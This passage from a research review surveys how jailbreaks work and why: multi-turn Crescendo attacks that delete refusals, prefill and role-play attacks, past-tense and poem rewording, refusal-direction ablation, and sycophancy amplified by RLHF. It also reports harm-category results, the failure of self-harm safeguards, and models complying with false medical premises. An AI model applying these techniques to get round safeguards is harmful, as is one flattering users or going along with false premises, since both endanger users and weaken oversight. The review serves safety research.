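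Other attacks described as multi-turn mostly succeed in the first turn. In *PsychJail* (2026), an attacking model had five turns to persuade each of four target models, but successful attacks took only 1.2 to 1.4 turns on average. The attacker's training rewarded early success, so this result is weak evidence about what a more patient attacker could do. *ADVERSA* (2026) found the same pattern in a very small test of more recent models. The attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations and against Gemini 3.1 Pro in one of five, always in the first round. The attacker recovered from a refusal by changing approach in only one conversation in the whole test.

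The largest comparison suggests that the effect of earlier conversation depends on the type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make payments they should not make. Five of its seven attack types had almost no successes, and the table combines them.

| Type of attack | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Forged receipts | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
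| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| The other five types | 4 of 17,135 | 5 of 16,587 |
| All seven | 10 of 38,204 | 130 of 36,436 |

Overall, attacks with several messages succeeded nearly 14 times as often as single-message attacks. Excluding the attacks that used forged receipts, they succeeded about twice as often, and even that estimate is uncertain because there were so few successes. The forged-receipt attacks also came from a single cluster of sessions. Like Response Attack, they put false material into the context for the model to build on, so the extra messages may matter mainly because they give an attacker somewhere to put that material.

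### When the conversation contains a refusal

Earlier text can also make a model less likely to produce harmful output. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, ran five-turn attacks on six models in seven languages, and 54.7% of the conversations produced a harmful reply. Of the about 29% that opened with a refusal, only 6.6% produced a harmful reply later.

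Part of this gap follows from how the Amazon researchers counted. A conversation was a success if any of its replies was harmful, and one that opened with a refusal had already used up its first chance. The English results allow a rough correction. There, 23.6% of conversations were harmful from the first reply and 40.9% by the fifth. If 29% of the English conversations also opened with a refusal, about 47% opened with a reply that was neither harmful nor a refusal, and roughly a third of those turned harmful later. A third against one in fifteen is still a big difference. (The same way of counting means that the rate could only rise as conversations got longer, so the increase from 23.6% to 40.9% is not in itself evidence that models weaken.)

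The corrected gap also doesn't show that the refusal protected the model. Presumably, the requests that models refuse immediately are the ones they are trained most firmly against, and they would have resisted those later anyway. Models immediately refused 49% of blunt questions from a public benchmark, compared with 12% of openings written by human testers.

Experiments give better evidence, and in most of them, refusals earlier in the context made models less likely to comply. Jordan cites a 2023 study in which adding artificial refusals to the context reduced attack success. In Jordan's own tests, unrelated refusals lowered compliance by 12 to 31 points on five models and raised it by 11 and 17 points on two others.

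Crescendo deletes refusals from the conversation. If a refusal in the context usually makes the next one more likely, much of the attack's success may come from these deletions. Any user who can edit a message or open a new chat can also remove a refusal. Singhania and colleagues left refusals in place, so their 6.6% applies to an attacker who continues the same conversation after a refusal.

A model may stop refusing once the user adds something new, even if its earlier refusal is still in the conversation. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studied conversations in which users clarified what they wanted after the first reply. Conversations that opened with a flat refusal ended up no safer than those that opened with a fuller answer, although a safer first reply did predict a safer conversation overall.

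### What decides which way the context pushes?

A harmless opening question can raise or lower a model's compliance with the next request. In the swearing test, a question about the history of profanity raised compliance from 36% to almost 100%. Jordan's harmless factual questions lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 points.

The most likely reason is how the second request relates to the first reply. If the first reply is a history of swearing, a request for the history of one swear word continues it. Jordan's conversations instead move from facts about a subject to a harsh opinion on it, and a model that has just given facts may be less likely to guess. This is only an inference from two very different experiments more than two years apart, and newer models may simply react differently to a harmless opening.

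Jordan's explanation, that a model tends to keep to the position in its last reply, accounts for escalation and most of the refusal results. It fits the results of *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) less well. That paper tested whether AI agents stuck to rules when an employee questioned their first answer. When the employee neutrally asked them to double-check, agents that had followed the rule kept to it 80% to 100% of the time, but agents that had broken it often corrected themselves. If models simply kept to their last position, the second group would have continued to break the rule. GLM was an exception, as it drifted away from its rule-following answers but persisted in its violations.

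The employee's question prompts the model to reconsider its last answer, whereas a Crescendo message prompts it to continue from that answer. In the bookshop, "tell me more about the one who is left" leaves the list of suspects unquestioned. "Should you be telling me this?" directs the chatbot back to its instructions, and most models would probably stop there.

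## Why does wording change whether a model refuses?

A question in the past tense, a remark about family, or an outline planted earlier in the conversation can each get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Safety may lose out to the other goals the model is trained for, or safety training may cover too few kinds of text. The model's internal refusal signal may be weak, or refusal may depend heavily on the first words of the reply. Models may also have picked up the social habits of the people who wrote their training text.

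More than one of these explanations can be true. Almost any successful jailbreak can be explained afterwards, so a good explanation should also predict which cues will fail.

### Competing goals and gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways in which safety training fails. In the first, called "competing objectives", a prompt makes a chatbot's training goals conflict. These goals are to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For example, when the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeable phrase, it answered requests that it normally refused. Training rewards models for following harmless instructions like this one, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such a phrase. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the required phrase to "Hello!"

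They called the second failure mismatched generalisation. Models learn from a wide variety of text, but safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. A model may therefore understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Their main example was Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64. Bisconti and colleagues interpret their results on poems the same way.

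If competing objectives are the problem, a cue should work by strengthening the model's tendency to give a helpful answer, even when the harmful request is stated openly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, classifies claims of an educational or research purpose as cues of this kind. But such claims made little difference in Luo and colleagues' tests.

If mismatched generalisation is the problem, a wording cue should work by making a request unlike the examples in safety training, and adding examples with that wording should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense, and the result is good causal evidence that training can correct this kind of failure. However, the model also refused more harmless requests, so some of the improvement may have come from greater general caution.

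Mismatched generalisation is hard to test more widely because companies rarely publish their safety training data. Without it, outsiders can't measure how unusual a prompt is for a given model, and they may call a prompt unfamiliar only because it worked.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve either problem, because greater size doesn't remove a conflict between goals, and a larger model understands more kinds of text that safety training may have missed. Later results on model size are mixed, and the tests of poems and of tones showed opposite patterns.

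### Refusal as a direction inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They looked at the formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The refusal direction, r, is the difference between the two averages:

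r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

An activation's projection onto r measures how far the activation extends in r's direction. Calculating it means multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in r, adding up the products, and dividing the total by r's length.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the bookshop chatbot has an average activation of (5, 3) on forbidden questions and (1, 0) on permitted ones. Then r is (4, 3). Its length is 5, and dividing r by its length gives (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that the chatbot refuses whenever the projection is above 4.

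| Question | Activation | Projection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the murderer? | (6, 2) | 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.0 | Refuses |
| Whose hand poured the wine? | (2, 3) | 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4 | Answers |
| How many pages does the novel have? | (1, 1) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 | Answers |
| How many pages, with r added | (5, 4) | 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 | Refuses |
| Who is the murderer, with the direction removed | (1.2, −1.6) | 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0 | Answers |

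The first two questions have the same answer, but the rewording lowers the projection from 6.0 to 3.4, which is below the threshold. The last two rows show the interventions that Arditi and colleagues carried out on 13 open models. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

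These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but not that ordinary rewording works by lowering the projection onto it. Arditi and colleagues did find that a jailbreak suppressed the direction, but the jailbreak used strings of optimised tokens rather than subtle changes in wording.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. With the safety direction removed,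 the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts unrelated to safety. *Minionese*, a 2026 paper on safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A weak refusal signal could mean that the model failed to detect the harm in a request, or that it detected the harm and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that a model can detect harm and still answer. Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token before the reply clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions calculated from these two positions had a similarity of only about 0.1.

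Zhao and colleagues tested what each direction does by telling a model that a user wanted to make a cake and asking whether this could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, and it answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. The directions therefore have different effects, although adding either can make a model refuse an ordinary harmless request.

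Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the activations of Qwen2, an open model, and tested it on persuasive prompts that had already jailbroken the model. It identified 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. In most of these cases, Qwen2's activations still indicated that the request was harmful, but this correlation doesn't explain why the model answered.

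Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, went further by changing the activations. They placed harmful requests in four kinds of role-play, such as a military intelligence task or a historical case study, and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic. Four open models refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests without the role-play, depending on the model and benchmark, but at most about 10% with it.

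The researchers then measured how well the activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A score of 1 means the separation was as good as it was without the role-play. When the role-play had removed a refusal, the separation was largely intact at the request itself (0.75 to 0.80) but much weaker at the tokens just before the reply (0.09 to 0.14). When the model still refused, the score at those later tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

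Adding back the missing part of the signal restored refusal in up to 100% of cases, but the researchers calculated this correction from the same requests they tested it on. A test on requests they had set aside gives stronger evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) with the same heads' outputs from a prompt without the fictional scenario, and harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points.

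This shows that the role-play changes refusal partly through those components. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that the weakened harm signal is the cause. Some of their other edits also made models refuse more in general, and one increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

Another reason for caution is that these apparent harm signals may partly reflect the style of the benchmark used to find them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, another 2026 study, tested a detector built from a model's activations. It flagged 97% of harmful requests phrased like those in AdvBench, a standard benchmark, but only 49% of unsafe requests phrased differently. Training the detector on more varied examples increased detection, but also raised false alarms on harmless prompts that sounded harmful from 12% to 64%. Chowdhury and colleagues'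 main results also come from AdvBench, although their matched harmless requests should reduce this problem.

### Do all jailbreaks look the same inside the model?

If every jailbreak weakened the same signal, a detector trained on some attacks should work on the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. They trained probes to predict from the prompt's last activation whether an attack would succeed. On the kinds of attack used in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

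The researchers then left one jailbreak method at a time out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. More complex probes didn't solve the problem. This is evidence against a single linear signature shared by all jailbreaks, at least in these models. Using the probes to alter activations changed how often the models complied, so the features the probes detected have some causal effect.

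However, the 35 methods included altered spellings and long runs of examples, which are much more conspicuous than a polite explanation or a change of tense. Subtle cues could still resemble each other more than they resemble those methods.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Persona prompts such as "Do Anything Now" left the harmfulness signal strong but weakened the refusal signal. Requests disguised as computer code weakened both. When one model repeatedly reworded a request until another answered it, the harmfulness signal fell but the refusal signal remained active.

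The reworded prompts succeeded despite an active refusal signal, which is hard to reconcile with the threshold in the bookshop example. This also conflicts with Chua and colleagues' own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. A projection measured at one layer and one token evidently isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

The evidence for conversations comes from a very small sample. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examined five successful Crescendo conversations in detail on Llama 3 8B and a version trained to resist jailbreaks. The researchers kept the final harmful reply the same and varied how much of the earlier conversation came before it. As they included more, a probe classified less of the reply as harmful. Adding just one earlier exchange usually caused the sharpest drop.

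Because the reply stayed the same, the earlier conversation must have caused the change in the activations. But the researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the model would then refuse, so the link between the activations and compliance is still only a correlation.

### The first words of a reply

Safety training may mainly teach a model how to begin its replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

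In tests on base models, which had received no safety training, starting replies with an apology and a refusal reduced the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. Starting safety-trained models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer had the opposite effect, raising the attack success rate from near zero to more than 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example refusals don't start to help and then stop halfway. Later in training, a model that always refuses from the first word almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

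A cue in the user's prompt could exploit this weakness by making an agreeable opening more likely. Suppose 80% of replies with an agreeable opening are harmful, compared with 2% of replies that open with a refusal. If a cue raises the chance of an agreeable opening from 10% to 40%, the share of harmful replies rises from 9.8% to 33.2%, even if the cue has no other effect on the reply.

The opening of a model's reply can determine what follows. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that setting the opening directly reduced Qwen2.5 1.5B's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 100% to 3%, while the internal harm signal stayed at full strength. Chua and colleagues found that harm signals can also return during a reply. In successful persona and rewording attacks, the activations during the answer resembled those for other harmful answers, but the model kept writing.

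Newer models have the same weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* tested 50 open models in 2026, including recent reasoning models, and all of them produced harmful answers under attacks of this kind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's near-total compliance, described in the previous section, came from the same kind of attack. But training can make safety last further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, also published in 2026, describes a method that suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Models trained this way resisted such attacks better.

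These experiments are less informative about subtle cues than their large effects suggest, because someone who changes only the wording of a prompt doesn't control the model's first tokens. The swearing test by Russinovich and colleagues is more relevant because earlier messages changed the likely first word of the reply.

Partial answers, such as a list of ingredients without the amounts, are also evidence that safety depends on more than the first few words of a response, because the model starts to help but still withholds the most useful details.

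### Habits learned from people

Meincke and colleagues tentatively attribute the effect of persuasion to social patterns in human text, which human feedback then strengthens.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of the feedback step for a related problem. Sycophancy, as they define it, is agreement with a user's false belief. Developers use people's judgements of different replies to train a reward model, which scores new replies, and then adjust the chatbot to score well without changing too much. In the ideal case, the new probability of reply y to prompt x is

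P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × e^(β × R(x, y)) / Z

where R is the reward, β sets how strongly training pursues it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user insists that a novel has ten chapters when it has twelve. Before this training, the chatbot agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70%. The reward model gives agreement a score of 1 and correction a score of 0.5, because raters preferred agreeable replies. If β is 2, the weights are 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.22 for agreement and 0.7 × e¹ ≈ 1.90 for correction. After training, the chatbot agrees about 54% of the time.

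Feedback can turn a modest preference among raters into a much larger change in a model's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments. But complying with a harmful request is different from agreeing with a user, and raters may strongly prefer that the model refuse such a request.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested the connection between sycophancy and refusal. They fine-tuned the base versions of three Qwen3.5 models on sycophantic replies mixed with ordinary instructions. They gave the models 296 harmful requests, with and without an added line that used praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to urge compliance. After the training, refusal rates for requests with the added line fell by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest.

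The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a method that limits how much sycophancy a model learns. During training, they added an activation linked to sycophancy so that the model's weights would change less to produce it, and then removed the activation before testing. In the largest model, refusals under pressure were 26.4 points higher than after ordinary sycophancy training, almost reversing the drop that training had caused. Refusals of direct requests improved only about a fifth as much.

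The social explanation predicts this, since a tendency to please should matter more when the prompt includes social pressure. Reducing sycophancy didn't reliably improve refusal of direct requests. In one version of the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points, but refusals also fell by 7.1 points.

Still, the experiment doesn't isolate social pressure. The added lines also included instructions to comply, so competing objectives could explain part of the effect. The researchers identified the sycophancy signal from seven kinds of situation, including complying with harmful requests, so their method may have acted on compliance directly. They also describe some of the most successful training settings as exploratory.

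### Which explanation fits which cue?

The table compares the explanations with the effects in the previous four sections.

| Explanation | Persuasion | Style | Purpose | Earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Partly fits, since pressure can make refusing seem unhelpful | Fits poorly, since a new tense gives no reason to help | Mixed, since a claimed purpose sometimes adds little | Partly fits, since continuing a task is normally helpful |
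| Mismatched generalisation | Uncertain, since the cues are everyday language | Fits well, especially for the past tense | Plausible where new phrasing replaces a blunt request | Fits well, since a defence built on single messages failed |
| Weak refusal signal | Fits, but the evidence is correlational | Plausible, but the study of verse looked at attention instead | Fits role-play, with causal evidence | Fits, but only in a few conversations |
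| Shallow safety training | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Fits the swearing test |
| Human social habits | Fits the seven principles but not every door-in-the-face result | Fits tone better than tense or verse | Plausible, since people often help those with a good reason | Fits gradual escalation |

Mismatched generalisation best explains why changes of style affect refusals. Replacing explicit terms changed whether Qwen3-14B refused, as we would expect if refusals depend on familiar words. Social habits may explain some of the differences between tones, such as why gentle prompts worked better than hostile ones, but they don't obviously explain why the past tense works better than the future.

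The effect of role-play seems to depend on more than a sympathetic character or a good excuse. Chowdhury and colleagues found that adding instructions about the task and the form of the answer to a fictional scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points, and that adding a persona to both raised it by a further 12.4. This favours the competing-objectives explanation, since following instructions is one of the goals that can outweigh safety. The instructions may also have influenced the first words of the reply.

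These explanations can describe successive steps in one process. If safety training covers too few kinds of text, the refusal signal could be weak for an unfamiliar prompt. The model would then be more likely to open agreeably, and shallow safety training would let it continue the answer. Experiments provide causal evidence for some of these steps, but they don't follow a single cue through all of them.

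The evidence is also uneven across models. Changing activations requires access to a model's internals, so the causal experiments used open models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The Qwen3.5 models in the sycophancy experiment are the newest, but they are base versions rather than finished chatbots. For recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, researchers changed prompts and compared the replies. This can show that a cue changed the compliance rate, but several of these explanations could account for the change.

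Some results don't follow from any of the explanations. For example, an unrelated refusal had opposite effects on Claude Opus 5 and on most of the other models Jordan tested. It is also unclear why four of the seven persuasion cues did worse than the plain question. A scene with a stranger or a famous scientist may make a request look more like a jailbreak, which could offset the cue's effect, but the study didn't test this.

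## What kinds of harmful output result?

An attack success rate counts a rude poem and a set of weapon instructions equally, so test designers also sort harmful outputs into categories. They most often use either the 12 hazards in MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark or the four risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which model providers can choose to sign.

### Two lists of harms

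Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, divide the 12 hazards into three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive)
- **Non-physical:** nonviolent crimes (including fraud, drug crimes and hacking), intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
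- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice (financial, medical, legal and electoral)

A model may describe most crimes but must not enable, encourage or endorse them. For example, it may write a story in which a character urges a friend to rob a bank, but it may not urge the user to rob one.

The EU list is shorter and covers larger harms. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

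The AILuminate and EU lists overlap on weapons and partly on hacking. AILuminate has no category for loss of control or for disinformation in general, while the four EU risks leave out self-harm, hate and sexual content. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says safety benchmarks for systemic risks are still in development, so there are fewer comparable results for the EU list.

### Forbidden output and added ability

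A jailbreak can succeed without giving anyone a new ability, as when Claude Fable 5 found flaws that weaker models could also find. The EU code's definitions distinguish forbidden output from added ability. For weapons and cyberattacks, the test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or significantly increases the damage they could do.

AILuminate makes a similar distinction when it assesses answers. Unless the user shows malicious intent, a model may give general information that is too indirect to act on, much as a search engine would. The model must not enable dangerous acts with uncommon knowledge, which includes both obscure material and public facts it has combined into a plan.

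Ghosh and colleagues designed the categories to classify hazardous content, not to assess the risk of actual harm. A high rate of unsafe answers shows that a model often broke the rules, but measuring how much those answers would help someone cause harm requires a separate test.

### Which categories give way most easily?

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, applied publicly known jailbreaks to 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The verse test by Bisconti and colleagues also included closed models. The table shows, by AILuminate category, the share of answers that each team's judges labelled unsafe before and after the attack.

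| Hazard | Known jailbreaks: before | Known jailbreaks: after | Verse: before | Verse: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 40.7% | 47.1% | 11.9% | 36.5% |
| Violent crimes | 24.8% | 44.2% | 9.0% | 46.6% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 20.1% | 43.6% | 6.8% | 45.1% |
| Defamation | 18.2% | 41.5% | 12.4% | 48.4% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.1% | 41.3% | 8.3% | 36.8% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.7% | 40.9% | 6.3% | 37.0% |
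| Nonviolent crimes | 17.7% | 40.0% | 10.8% | 50.1% |
| Sex-related crimes | 18.1% | 38.1% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| Hate | 11.1% | 36.8% | 5.4% | 39.7% |
| Privacy | 14.9% | 36.2% | 8.1% | 52.8% |
| Specialised advice | 15.1% | 35.4% | 5.1% | 40.4% |
| Intellectual property | 11.9% | 34.1% | 7.9% | 44.2% |
| All 12 | 20.1% | 39.9% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Sexual content has the highest rate under known jailbreaks and the lowest in verse. Across the 12 categories, the rank correlation between the two "after" columns is about −0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship.

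The two tests agree better on the increases, with a rank correlation of about 0.55. In both, the rate rose least for sexual content, then for suicide and self-harm, then for child sexual exploitation. A small increase doesn't necessarily mean strong protection. In the first test, 41% of the answers on sexual content were unsafe before any attack, which left less room for an increase. The developer may also have chosen to allow some of those answers, since AILuminate treats sexual content as a feature that some products offer deliberately.

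Goel and colleagues conclude that no one category or small group of categories accounts for the jailbreaks' overall effect. In 11 of the 12 categories, the increase was within 6 points of the average. The category with the largest increase depends on the attack. It was hate for known jailbreaks and privacy for verse. The past-tense questions described earlier worked especially well for hacking and fraud.

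The two tests used different models and judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Comparing categories within one test isn't straightforward either, because the rules for what counts as unsafe differ by category. For example, financial advice without a disclaimer counts as one unsafe answer, and so does help with a weapon.

The most detailed figures for the EU risks come from the 20 poems that Bisconti and colleagues wrote by hand and sent to the same 25 models.

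| EU risk | Poems | Average attack success rate | Lowest and highest poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 6 | 78% | 68% and 84% |
| Loss of control | 4 | 68% | 60% and 76% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 7 | 53% | 32% and 68% |
| Harmful manipulation | 3 | 44% | 24% and 60% |

Cyber requests succeeded most often, but the poems have no prose versions for comparison, and there are very few poems for each risk. Success rates for the weapons poems alone vary by 36 percentage points, so replacing one or two poems could change how the risks rank.

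Success rates also don't measure how much work an attack took. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the time needed to find biological misuse jailbreaks rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

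The FAR.AI speaker attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. That would explain why protection is so uneven. Developers have a strong reason to work hardest on biological weapons, and an attacker who wants something else may face much weaker safeguards.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The most expensive model to jailbreak cost over a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

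### Self-harm

In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) of Northeastern University tested whether an academic or hypothetical framing could get chatbots to disregard a user's stated intention to hurt themselves. They ran one script about self-harm and another about suicide on six chatbots. In each script, the user first stated their intent directly. Later messages presented the questions as academic or hypothetical, but the user never withdrew the statement.

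Safeguards failed on four of the six systems in the self-harm script and on two in the suicide script. The paid version of ChatGPT and Perplexity failed both. Gemini Flash 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed only the self-harm script, while Pi and the free version of ChatGPT passed both. (The paper's introduction says that five systems failed at least one script, but its results show four.)

The failures varied in seriousness. The two systems that failed both scripts gave specific and dangerous information, and a practising doctor confirmed that the models' claims could lead to lethal harm. Claude gave only general academic information and named no methods, so counting its answer as a failure is a strict judgement. The researchers adapted some prompts to individual systems and reported each result as a pass or a failure. Their findings show that such failures could happen in 2025, but not how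 often.

The scripts also show that the models used context poorly. The user's first message signaled danger much more strongly than the later mention of research signaled safety. A student who asks about suicide prevention should get a useful answer, but the same question calls for a different response if the user said a few minutes earlier that they intended to die.

The distinction between forbidden output and added ability is also less useful here. Information that someone could find elsewhere can still be dangerous in a crisis, because it removes a delay. Schoene and Canca point out that distraction and more time between thought and action can protect people from an impulse. They argue that a disclosure like this should always trigger robust protections, but they leave open what, if anything, should later switch those protections off.

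Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that he could get past its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions.

In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It argued that he had violated its terms of use by circumventing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither filing is a court's finding. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give a dangerous response when a request is framed differently.

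Other families have since sued OpenAI. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which brings cases on behalf of families and users, announced three more lawsuits, whose claims are also allegations. One is over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Disinformation

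Politeness is a subtle cue. In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects models' responses to requests for false social media posts about 11 topics, including vaccines, climate change and the shape of the Earth. They collected 19,800 posts from four OpenAI models, all now old. Two of the researchers independently checked every post and disagreed on fewer than 1%.

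Each prompt described Sam, a character who likes to spread disinformation, and asked for a post that Sam might write. The polite version opened with "Would you please", while the impolite one included a complaint about wasted time. For the two newer models, the researchers also varied the system prompt, which described the model as either "an AI assistant" or "a helpful assistant". The table shows how often the models produced disinformation.

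| Model and system prompt | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 (no system prompt) | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 (no system prompt) | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "an AI assistant" | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, "a helpful assistant" | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "an AI assistant" | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "a helpful assistant" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tone made a large difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo only when the system prompt didn't call the model helpful. Without that word, compliance was 66 points higher for polite requests than for impolite ones. Adding it raised compliance with impolite requests by the same amount. A developer could easily have included the word without thinking about disinformation.

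The experiment doesn't isolate politeness very well. Vinay and colleagues used one wording for each tone, and the impolite one was also urgent. They had asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a polite prompt that a model would probably fulfil and an impolite one that it probably wouldn't, so the wordings may differ in other ways that affect compliance. Every prompt also included a fictional character, Sam, so the study can't show how the models would have responded without one.

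GPT-4 showed a different problem because it complied with nearly every request, leaving almost no refusals for a polite cue to prevent. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* similarly found that models broadly complied with such requests without a jailbreak. The test of Gemini 3 Pro by Kowal and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that newer models can have this problem too.

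Anyone can already write a false post. Language models add the ability to produce thousands in different voices or tailor each one to its reader. The EU code's definition of harmful manipulation concerns large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so one flat-Earth post from a model is only weak evidence of that risk.

### Medical answers built on false premises

A user can get harmful output without wanting any. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies requests that treat two names for the same drug as different drugs. For example, someone who doesn't know that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. If the model makes up a comparison instead of saying they are the same drug, it could mislead the person about what they are taking, and someone who took both could get a double dose.

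The researchers tested five models on 50 pairs of drug names. They chose names the models could already match almost perfectly, so the models had the knowledge to correct the false premise. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini went along with it every time. Llama 3 8B did so in 47 cases, and Llama 3 70B in 29.

Telling the model that it could reject the request and prompting it to recall the relevant facts first both helped. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained that the names referred to the same drug. Without them, both models had complied with almost every request. Llama 3 8B also rejected many more requests with the additions, but mostly without explaining the mistake.

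Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear rejections. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 30% to 99%. The training also carried over to false premises about writers, singers and places.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 logical requests and Llama 3 8B with only 12. The sample is small, but these results suggest that the models had partly learned to reject requests of this general form. The researchers, however, say that the fine-tuned models didn't become too reluctant to answer.

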